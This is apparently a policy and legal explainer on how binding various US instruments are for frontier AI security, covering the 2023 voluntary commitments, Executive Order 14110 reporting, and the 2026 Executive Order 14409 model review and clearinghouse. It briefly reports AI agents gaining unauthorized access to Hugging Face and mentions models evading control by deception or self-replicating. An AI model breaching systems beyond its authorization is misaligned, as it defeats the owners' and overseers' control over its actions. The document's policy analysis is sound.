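# Executive frameworks and binding law for the security of frontier AI

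## What makes a security rule binding on an AI developer

Frontier AI models are the most capable of their time, and a small number of companies build them, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. The US government wants these companies to keep their models secure, but so far it has mostly asked rather than required them to do so. Lawyers at Cravath, Swaine & Moore told Slaughter and May, in *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), that no single comprehensive federal law governs AI in the United States. Developers' security commitments and obligations come from a mix of state statutes, presidential orders, testing agreements and company pledges. For example, Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed in June 2026, directed federal agencies to design a voluntary review of new models. The risk a company takes by declining such a request depends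 on the kind of legal instrument behind it.

### What frontier AI security covers

Frontier AI security means protecting models from theft and tampering, limiting their misuse, and keeping them inside the systems they have permission to use.

Someone can steal a model by copying its weights, the numbers learned in training that make it up. In the simplest case, an intruder would break into a developer's servers and download the file that holds the weights.

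Misuse is the harmful use of a model by people with ordinary access to it, above all in cyberattacks. A criminal group might have a model search a hospital's software for a flaw and then write the code to exploit it. Arnold & Porter warned in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) that attackers already use AI tools to find and weaponize such flaws faster than most organizations can patch them.

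The last part concerns agents, models that act on computer systems by themselves instead of only answering questions. In July 2026, many AI agents gained unauthorized access to the open-source platform Hugging Face. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (Baker Botts, 2026) singled out this incident among a wave of autonomous breaches.

Policy writers often separate AI safety from AI security. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the alignment of models with human values as an example of safety, and protection from outside threats such as cyberattacks as an example of security. The Hugging Face intrusion fits neither category well, because the intruders were AI systems. Different threats also need different remedies. For example, encrypting a model's weights does not stop a paying customer from using the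 model to commit crimes.

### Five instruments, in order of legal force

Binding law means a statute, or a rule or order issued under a statute, that a government or court can enforce against a company. Several instruments that developers deal with every month are not binding in this sense.

The weakest kind of rule is a company's promise. It can be a pledge signed by several firms or a company safety framework, in which a developer sets out the dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) classes voluntary frameworks and industry codes as soft law and lists among their advantages that they can be drafted quickly and with help from the firms that will follow them. A company that abandons its promise faces no legal penalty. In September 2026 six companies signed an accord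 that *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes as a single page on audits and controls. It had no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding".

When a developer signs an agreement with an agency, the agency has written terms it can cite. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that the government has since renamed, tests models under such agreements. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Digital Policy Alert (*Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, 2026) reports that the newer agreements let the government evaluate models before public release and again after deployment, and that developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced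 or removed. But an agreement applies only to the companies that sign it, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not cover all frontier developers or provide for public transparency about the tests. The terms can also change for political reasons. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI said it had renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

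An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to federal agencies. It has more legal authority than a testing agreement, but it may affect a company less because the people who have to obey it work for the government.

Presidents have no general power to legislate. According to *Executive Orders*, a guide for members of Congress, an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated (Richards, 2021). According to a 1957 House committee staff study quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2001), a president has no authority over private people except where the Constitution or a statute grants it, and executive orders usually affect them only indirectly.

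The leading case is about steel. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take possession of most of the country's steel mills, to avert the effects of a strike. The companies sued. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional, because no statute and no clause of the Constitution authorized it. Justice Robert Jackson wrote a separate opinion that courts still use, and it sorts presidential acts by what Congress has done about the matter:

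- If Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight" where the outcome is hard to predict.
- If the act goes against the will of Congress, presidential power is at its "lowest ebb".

If a suitable statute authorized the president to order every AI developer to encrypt its weights, such an order would have the strongest legal footing in Justice Jackson's *Youngstown* framework. Without that statute, the order would fall at best in Jackson's "zone of twilight," where presidential authority is uncertain, and *Youngstown*, which struck down President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, would be the obvious precedent against it.

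Richards gives an example of an order backed by a statute. The Defense Production Act lets the president allocate materials and require companies to put defense-related contracts first, but he must make certain findings before using it to control the civilian market. In April 2020, Trump made those findings for meat and poultry and directed the Secretary of Agriculture to take action to keep processors operating. Congress had granted the power years earlier, and the order only decided when and on what to use it. By contrast, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), cites no particular statute as its source of power and states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing.

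The Supreme Court applied the same distinction in August in *Trump v. California* (2026), when it let the administration proceed for the time being with an order on postal ballots. It reasoned that the states suing over the order probably lacked standing because the order "neither requires nor forbids anything of anyone outside the Executive Branch". The Court left open whether carrying out the order would be lawful. The same limit applies to a September 2026 order in which Trump directed agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter, in *What’s In A Name?* (2026), told clients that this order changes no statute and puts no obligation on private parties, and that only Congress can change the legal definition of AI.

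Executive orders are also easy to undo. An order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, but a successor can normally revoke it by signing another, without asking Congress, unless Congress has written the order's content into a statute. Richards gives an example from federal contracting. George H. W. Bush ordered in 1992 that most federal contracts require the contractor to post a notice telling employees that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush restored the requirement in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. On January 20, 2025, Trump rescinded Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, ending what Linklaters, in *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, summarizes as testing and reporting requirements for developers.

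A rule or order that an agency issues under a statute binds companies, and presidents usually impose requirements on private firms through such rules and orders. *The White House Sets Forth Vision for AI Procurement and Deployment* (Covington, 2025) recounts that the 2023 order directed the Commerce Department to establish reporting requirements for developers of certain powerful models. A rule covers a whole class of companies, and the agency normally has to publish a proposal and consider comments before making the rule final. An order under a statute can be quicker and can single out one company. The export control directive is such an order, which the Commerce Department uses to restrict the transfer of a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. A binding instrument also gives companies something to challenge in court. The Administrative Procedure Act does not let courts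 review the president's own acts directly, but Richards notes that they can set aside an agency's action under an executive order if it conflicts with the governing statute.

A statute is the most binding kind of rule. A legislature can define which developers it covers, fix their duties, name an enforcer and set penalties, and a new president cannot revoke it by executive order. State statutes are also vulnerable to preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter. A fully enforceable statute may still be lenient, requiring a developer only to publish a plan.

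### How a voluntary rule gains force

Companies do sometimes comply with instruments that cannot compel them, and for reasons more solid than goodwill.

The government can bind a developer by being its customer. A company has no duty to sell to the Pentagon, but if it wants the sale it must accept the terms, which can include security requirements that no statute imposes. *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) argues that although Executive Order 14409 disclaims a licensing mandate, federal procurement can impose one anyway. Arnold & Porter likewise expects that voluntary standards may become procurement requirements. The reversals on union notices all operated through contract clauses. Courts can limit this power, as in 1996, when a federal appeals court struck down an order that barred the government from contracting with employers who permanently replaced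 lawful strikers. Contract terms also don't bind a developer that can do without federal business.

Consumer-protection law can also hold a company to its own security claims. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive acts or practices, so a company that falsely tells the public its product is secure in some specific way can face a case over the statement, even if no law required the security measure. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy on how Section 5 applies to AI companies. *The FTC Wants Your AI to Tell the Truth* (McDonald Hopkins, 2026) describes the proposal as concerning hidden ideological aims in model outputs, not security, but an FTC investigation of leading AI companies later that year also looked at possible deception. State attorneys general have similar statutes, and Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) finds that they are already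 enforcing general consumer-protection law against AI practices rather than waiting for AI-specific laws.

How far deception law binds a developer depends on how its security claims are worded. An investigator can test a factual claim such as "We encrypt our weights" but could hardly test "We are committed to strong security." Deception law also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. After the November 2026 elections, WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), advised companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to confirm that those commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. Saying nothing may not be a complete defense, though, because in Arnold & Porter's view voluntary commitments can over time shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed them.

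Fear of something worse can also lead a developer to comply. Executive Order 14409 sets no penalty for staying out of the review, which Arnold & Porter interprets as leaving agencies room to create incentives. By July 2026 the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how such measures affect industry compliance. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in the postal-ballot case, drew on a 1963 decision to argue that people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. Her argument concerned state election officials, but it also applies to a company whose regulator has just acted against a competitor. Fear is the hardest of these pressures to demonstrate, because a firm that joins a voluntary program out of fear has every reason to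 call it cooperation. Fear also probably weakens if no statute allows officials to carry out the threat.

### Five questions to ask of any security rule

The label on an instrument settles less than one might expect. Five questions get at the rest.

1. Whom does it bind? Possible answers run from federal agencies alone, through the companies that signed, to every developer above some threshold.
2. What must they do? "Protect the weights" leaves nearly everything to the company. A duty to encrypt them and report any theft within three days does not.
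3. Who can check? It may be the company itself, an auditor, an agency, or the public.
4. What follows a breach? Embarrassment, a lost contract and a fine are very different deterrents.
5. How can the rule end? Some rules need a vote in Congress to remove them, and others need only an edit to a web page.

A hypothetical developer announces on its website that it keeps its model weights encrypted and lets no single employee copy them. The table shows the status of that promise under each instrument.

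| Instrument | Whom it binds | What they must do | Who can check | What follows a breach | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company promise | The developer, by its word only | What the announcement describes | Whoever the developer lets in | Bad publicity, or a deception case if the claim was false | The developer withdraws it |
| Agreement with an agency | The developer that signed | Meet the agreed terms, such as letting the agency test the protections | The agency, as far as the terms allow | Whatever remedy the agreement contains, if any | The parties renegotiate or leave |
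| Executive order without a statute behind it | Federal agencies | Write guidance on weight security, or propose a rule | The White House | Consequences for officials, none for the developer | Any president revokes it |
| Agency rule under a statute | Every developer within the rule | Encrypt the weights and restrict copying | The agency, with its statutory powers | The penalties in the statute | The agency repeals it, a court sets it aside, or Congress overrides it |
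| Statute | Every developer within its definition | Meet the duties in the text | The enforcer that the text names | The penalties in the text | The legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down; federal law may preempt a state statute |

For model weights, who can check compliance may matter more than the order of the table's rows suggests. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so customers notice nothing and the developer may not find out for months. A statute with heavy fines but no inspections could therefore protect the weights less well than an unenforceable promise from a company that lets a competent auditor inspect its servers.

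## The White House commitments of 2023 and the reporting order that followed

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained promises from AI developers, and in October it issued an executive order directing the Commerce Department to make some of them report to the government. Both the promises and the order covered protecting model weights and testing models for dangerous abilities. Researchers have since scored the companies on the promises, but the reports are confidential, so outsiders know far more about the results of the promises, the weaker measure, than about those of the order.

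### What the companies promised

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments, of which four concern frontier AI security:

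- Companies committed to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. For every major public release within scope, testers were to look at dangers such as help with weapons, help with finding and exploiting software flaws, and the capacity of a model to copy itself.
- They would work toward sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.
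- They would "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". This included "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it" and "a robust insider threat detection program", which looks for employees who might steal or leak the weights.
- They would offer bounties, contests or prizes to outsiders who reported weaknesses, or add AI systems to the bounty programs they already had.

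The other four promises dealt with labels for AI-generated sound and images, public reports on new models, research on societal risks, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

The promise to secure model weights set no fixed standard. Companies were to keep the weights in "an appropriately secure environment", and each company decided what was appropriate. Its insider-threat program had to match the protection it gave its most valuable trade secrets, so a company that guarded those secrets badly could guard its weights badly too and still meet the commitment.

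The promises also applied to fewer models than the headlines implied. In the July version, commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful than any already released, and it listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the released models. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought this explicit focus on frontier models notable. Read literally, the July version excluded GPT-4's weights, and a company whose models never surpassed the best of July 2023 had promised nothing about its weights. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best one. This added developers behind the frontier but still excluded models already on sale.

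No one was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their commitments. The White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a set of reactions from the think tank Center for a New American Security, Paul Scharre also called them a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation. The next international round of commitments, agreed in Seoul in May 2024, was also voluntary.

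### How the companies scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the commitments, and gathered what each company had published by December 31, 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 decisions and settled the rest in discussion with their coauthors. If an indicator concerned a particular model, the researchers judged the company by its flagship model.

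The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The companies scored below their overall average on three of the four security promises.

| Promise | What the researchers looked for | Average score | Companies at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Internal testing, outside testers, coverage of all the listed risks | 35% | 6 |
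| Information sharing | Sharing with companies, sharing with government, joining a forum, a forum that shares information on risks | 53% | 0 |
| Weight security | Cybersecurity for weights, an insider threat program, access limited by job | 23% | 10 |
| Reports from outsiders | New bounties or prizes, AI systems included in existing bounty programs | 34% | 8 |

Even the 53% for information sharing overstates how much the companies shared, because every company earned a point for belonging to a government-run consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned a point for sharing non-public information with the government, for their 2024 testing agreements with the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). They were also the only companies that showed they had tested for all the risks on the White House list.

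The overall average also overstates how well companies did, because those that made no audio or image models received full marks for labeling such content. This raised the average for that promise to 92%. Without that promise's four indicators, the overall average drops to about 47%.

The paper's abstract gives an average weight-security score of 17%, with 11 companies at zero, but its tables give 23%, with ten at zero. Palantir, a data-analytics company, accounts for the whole difference. The text lists it among the zeros, while the tables give it a point for each of the three indicators. The tables probably show the final count, because the overall average of 53.3% is correct only if Palantir's three points are included. On either count, most signatories had published nothing that satisfied the researchers on any of the three indicators.

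Wang and colleagues scored public disclosure, so a zero means that their search found no company document good enough to earn the point, not that the company left its weights unprotected. A developer could keep its weights on isolated machines, screen everyone with access to them and still score zero because it had published nothing about these measures. Anthropic's safety policy described tools for managing access, but the company lost the point for limiting access because the policy did not specifically mention access to weights. The scores could also overstate security. The researchers relied on the companies' own publications and used no press reports or outside analysis, so a company with a well-written security page and poor security would have scored well.

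Companies also have a legitimate reason to say little about how they protect model weights, since a detailed account of their defenses can help a thief. Wang and colleagues concede that full transparency could undermine security, but argue that because at least one company satisfied each indicator, the others could probably reveal more without weakening security. A thief would probably gain little from learning that a company has an insider threat program.

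The low scores on testing are harder to excuse. The researchers treat the public reports on new models as the only thing the companies had promised to publish, but the red-teaming commitment also includes "publicly disclosing their red-teaming and safety procedures". The companies therefore promised to describe how they test, at least for models within scope, though they never promised to describe how they protect their weights. Six of them had published nothing that earned a point for testing.

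The scores also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for those that signed in September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that the largest developers had joined, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the rest. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. Measuring an effect would require a record of what each company did before it signed, and nobody kept one. On the first anniversary, MIT Technology Review asked the original seven companies what had changed, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on information sharing and outside reporting.

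The researchers recommend that future commitments be more precise, fit each company's role, and require a public progress report, for example after six months. Fit affects how to read the average score for weight security, because some signatories largely do not develop models, and a promise to guard model weights made little sense for them. A zero for Salesforce is therefore much less worrying than a zero for a company at the frontier.

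### The reporting order

On October 30, 2023, Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). Most of the order gave tasks to federal agencies, but section 4.2 also applied to private companies. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained, general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful automated cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception.

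The companies had to report on three matters:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected the training process against sophisticated threats;
- who owned and possessed the weights, and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run for certain dangers, including help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and self-replication.

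Anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report it, including its location and computing power. A separate part of the section, based on emergency economic powers instead of the Defense Production Act, required Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report foreign customers training large models.

Section 4.2 required developers only to report. They did not have to encrypt their weights, pass a test or wait for approval, and a company could comply by truthfully describing weak protections. The Defense Production Act makes willful refusal to report a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

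Until Commerce defined its own thresholds, the order covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also covered any cluster in one data center with very fast internal connections and a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. Running continuously at that capacity, such a cluster would take a million seconds, or about 12 days, to reach 10²⁶ operations.

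A practical advantage of a threshold based on computing power is that a developer can calculate the size of a training run before it starts, while it can test a model's abilities only once there is a model to test. But computing power is only a proxy for danger, and as methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less of it. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The drafting also left a gap because the temporary threshold did not expressly require a model to be a dual-use foundation model, as Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* pointed out.

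### The survey and the unfinished rule

Commerce met the 90-day deadline. On January 26, 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also handles export controls, sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models.

In September 2024 the bureau published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) to make the reporting permanent. Every quarter, companies above the threshold would notify the bureau of any such training run or cluster they planned for the next six months. They would have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to answer follow-up questions. A company that dropped below the threshold would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing. The proposal kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models, left biological models to a separate survey,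 and raised the connection speed at which a group of machines would count as a cluster.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies would have to file, and that the work would take all of them a combined 5,000 hours a year. It also acknowledged that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" at the time. itbb, in *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, claims that the threshold never applied to any model before the order ended. Even if that is right about finished models, it understates the order's reach, because the duty also covered companies that intended to train a model above the threshold, and the 2024 survey had already compelled such companies to answer.

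The answers to that survey probably described how developers protected their weights, information that Wang and colleagues could not find. The public can't use the answers to judge developers, because the Defense Production Act forbids publishing such information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defense. Confidentiality makes sense for details of security systems, and it may have made companies more candid. But it also prevents anyone outside the government from knowing whether the survey led any developer to improve its security, or whether officials acted on the answers.

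Comments on the proposed rule closed on October 11, 2024. Commerce had not finalized it when Biden left office in January 2025, and it appears never to have issued a final version or a notice of withdrawal. So the only reports Commerce is known to have compelled under section 4.2 came through the survey.

### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

The order could bind companies only if the Defense Production Act gave the president the power to do so. Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War, and Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) described the order as applying a 73-year-old national security law to a booming industry. Biden used section 705, in Title VII of the Act, which lets the president gather information, whereas Trump's 2020 order on meat processors had used the allocation powers in Title I.

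The wording of section 705 favors the government. It lets the president use regulations, subpoenas or other means to obtain information and reports from "any person", as may be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act. Congress added that this power covers studies of whether US industry can support the national defense. The Bureau of Industry and Security already used it to survey industrial sectors about topics such as supply chains, research and employment.

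The bureau defended the AI rule on the same ground. It argued that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software already used AI, so the government had to know whether US companies were building models that the defense industry could use and whether those models were reliable. The government also had to know whether a hostile actor could disable or manipulate them, so weight security and other cyber protections mattered too. The bureau also argued that the results of dangerous-capability tests would help the country prepare for adversaries who used such models. Congress had made this kind of argument easier over the years. According to testimony to the House Financial Services Committee (2024), it had broadened the Act's definition of national defense, which now includes homeland security.

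Critics thought the Defense Production Act was a poor fit for the order. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, observed that the order was driven by worries about broader "societal harms", including algorithmic discrimination and job losses, yet its testing and reporting requirements rested on a Cold War defense law. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* called both the AI order and Biden's use of the Act to address drug shortages an overreach, and urged Congress to reevaluate the law.

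The government's reasoning would also justify permanent reporting in most industries, because it rests on the chance that the military might want a product, and the armed forces buy software, food, vehicles and medicine. The order required information "on an ongoing basis", whereas a study of an industry normally ends. The proposed rule went further by adding a fourth topic for reports, which covered other information on safety and reliability and any "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". It attributed this topic to the order, which lists only three.

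The survey seems easier to defend than the quarterly reporting requirement. It asked companies how well they protect a technology that the military plans to use, which is close to what section 705 describes. The reporting requirement had no end date and officials could extend its list of subjects, so it would have been more open to legal challenge. No court appears to have ruled on the question before the order was revoked. Congress could still settle it by amending the Act's definitions to expand or restrict its scope, an option that the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* sets out.

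Even as the government read it, section 705 allowed officials to ask how a developer protected its weights, but not to order better protection.

### What the revocation ended

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 and many other orders through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. Order 14110 had lasted less than 15 months. Its revocation removed the instruction to collect reports, which was the main basis for the proposed rule. Because the rule was unfinished, Trump did not have to repeal it through the slower procedure required for a final rule.

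The underlying power survived because Section 705 is part of a statute, and Commerce held its authority to run surveys under an older order from 2012. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reported in early 2026 that the Act's latest extension ran through September of that year, so any use after that date depends on a further extension. The article was about Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's threat to use the Act against Anthropic, probably under Title I. In Lawfare's view, Biden's order had made it harder for the company to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all, although a demand under Title I would go much further than a request for information and would need its own legal justification.

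Wang and colleagues note that the voluntary commitments also stayed in place when Trump rescinded the order, and that the companies had said they intended to honor them until regulation on the same issues arrived. After January 2025, developers that had promised to protect their unreleased weights were still bound by that promise, but no standing federal order any longer required Commerce to ask them how they were doing it.

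## The 2026 executive order and its confidential review framework

After revoking Biden's order, the Trump administration resisted new rules for AI developers for more than a year. It changed course in the spring of 2026, when AI models became good enough at finding software flaws to alarm officials. On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to show the government their most capable models early. To carry out the order, agencies wrote a review framework dated July 31, which the White House has kept confidential.

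### Why the administration acted

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organizations, through an early-access program called Project Glasswing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. These are flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't patched. Attackers can use such a model to exploit the same flaws that defenders use it to find and fix, so the executive order mainly tries to give defenders a head start.

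OpenAI was briefing federal agencies that month on its own security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, and preparing to brief US allies, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

The government was also in a dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labeled the company a "supply chain risk", which bars defense contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* attributes the label to Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, tested Mythos despite the dispute.

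### The signing that Trump called off

Officials had considered vetting models before release since at least the spring. Tom's Hardware relays reports that an early draft would have made this vetting mandatory, but by May the plan was voluntary. On May 20 the White House invited leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the following afternoon. About three hours before the ceremony, with some executives already in the air, the White House called it off. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the US lead over China.

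In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) write that David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, called the president that morning. Sacks reportedly relayed industry fears that a voluntary review would become a licensing system, slow American developers and let China take the lead. Others in Trump's coalition wanted more oversight. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly among those who favored signing, and Steve Bannon and more than 60 figures aligned with Trump's movement had just urged the president to require testing.

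Twelve days after the cancelled ceremony, Trump signed an order with the same title. The main change was to cut the period of government access from up to 90 days to up to 30. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who opposed the order, found it otherwise almost identical to the leaked draft. Sacks now supported it, saying companies could take part without delaying their releases.

The shorter window would also reduce the number of models under review at once. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, had pointed to a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. At that rate, if every model qualified and used its full window, the government would be reviewing about six models at any time with 90-day windows and about two with 30-day windows, though it would have less time to examine each one.

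### How section 3 works

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a classified test of cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework around it. Under the text in the Federal Register, a developer that takes part would go through the following steps:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model.
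2. Officials assess the model's cyber capabilities with the classified benchmark. They share such assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
3. The NSA director decides whether the model is covered, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the CISA director and others.
4. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
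5. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered or for agreeing on the partners. Chilson warned that officials could use these gaps to pick winners and losers.

The order is also unclear about the NSA director's role. It tells agencies to determine the threshold for a covered model, then adds that the NSA director makes "such a determination". Read strictly, this gives the director power over the threshold but leaves open who applies it to a particular model. Lawyers have generally read it as giving the director both powers. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, for example, describes the director as having final authority over which models meet the threshold.

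Giving outsiders access to an unreleased model is risky for developers, so the order makes the government's access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Agencies still had to work out the details. These requirements protect developers from leaks by the government, but Section 3 places no matching duty on developers to protect their own weights and does not request information on how they keep agents inside authorized systems. Biden's order had at least required companies to report how they secured their weights. The new order's opening section mentions theft by adversaries, but the order's benchmark assesses only a model's cyber capabilities.

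The order also creates no rights against the government, so a developer could not use it to enforce the promised protections. If officials leaked details of a model or kept testing it past the thirtieth day, the developer could sue only under a contract or another law.

Section 3 ends by disclaiming mandatory licensing. The clause stops officials only from citing section 3 as authority for a license, though supporters of the order have described it as a ban on licensing. Officials can still use a statute that already lets them restrict a product, and a later section of the order preserves the powers that agencies have by law.

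Elsewhere the order does rely on binding law. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. Congress had already made such intrusions a crime, so the section creates no new offense.

### When the 30 days end

Under the order, the government may have a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to trusted partners, which comes before general release. A Reuters report in TechCentral, *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*, describes this correctly, but news reports often count the 30 days back from public release. Gorge News Center's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) does so, and TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* refers to a review period of up to 30 days before release.

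Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to its partners on September 1. The government could have access from August 2. If the partners then use the model for six weeks before its public release, the public gets it on October 13, 72 days after the government did. The order doesn't limit the length of the partner stage, so this gap could be much longer.

The government can influence who gets the model at a stage that the common reading omits. That reading also omits the possible delay for defenders. A bank or software company that could use the model to find and fix its own security flaws may have to wait up to 30 days to start.

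The order has no separate timetable for a developer that skips the partner stage and releases a model to the public. In that case the government would presumably get the 30 days before public release, and the usual description would be correct.

### The vulnerability clearinghouse

Finding a flaw helps defenders only if someone fixes it. Section 2 of the order gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. Reports call it GOLD EAGLE, a name that does not appear in the order. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure work with it voluntarily.

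The clearinghouse has to coordinate the search for flaws, check which ones are real, and set priorities for fixing them and distributing the patches. Suppose three companies use their models to search the same widely used web server for flaws, and each reports 200 possible ones. The people who maintain the server would have 600 reports to read, many of them duplicates or mistakes. The clearinghouse could merge the duplicates, discard the mistakes and tell the maintainers which flaws to fix first.

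Without one, developers contact maintainers themselves. While testing its next model, Astra, OpenAI found that the model had discovered two zero-day vulnerabilities and used them in combination. The company said it was disclosing both to the maintainers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Direct contact works for two flaws but would be harder for the thousands that Mythos found.

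Frazier and Rozenshtein do not see why the Treasury, rather than CISA or the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), should run the clearinghouse, and suggest that Bessent's large role in AI policy may explain the choice. The NSA's involvement is a harder problem because the agency defends government systems but also gathers intelligence by exploiting flaws in other people's software, so it may want some flaws left unpatched. The order does not address this conflict, and a company deciding whether to report its findings might well ask about it.

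Small organizations have less to contribute but may need the most help. The order also directs CISA to make security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, easier to get for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

### CAISI beside the NSA

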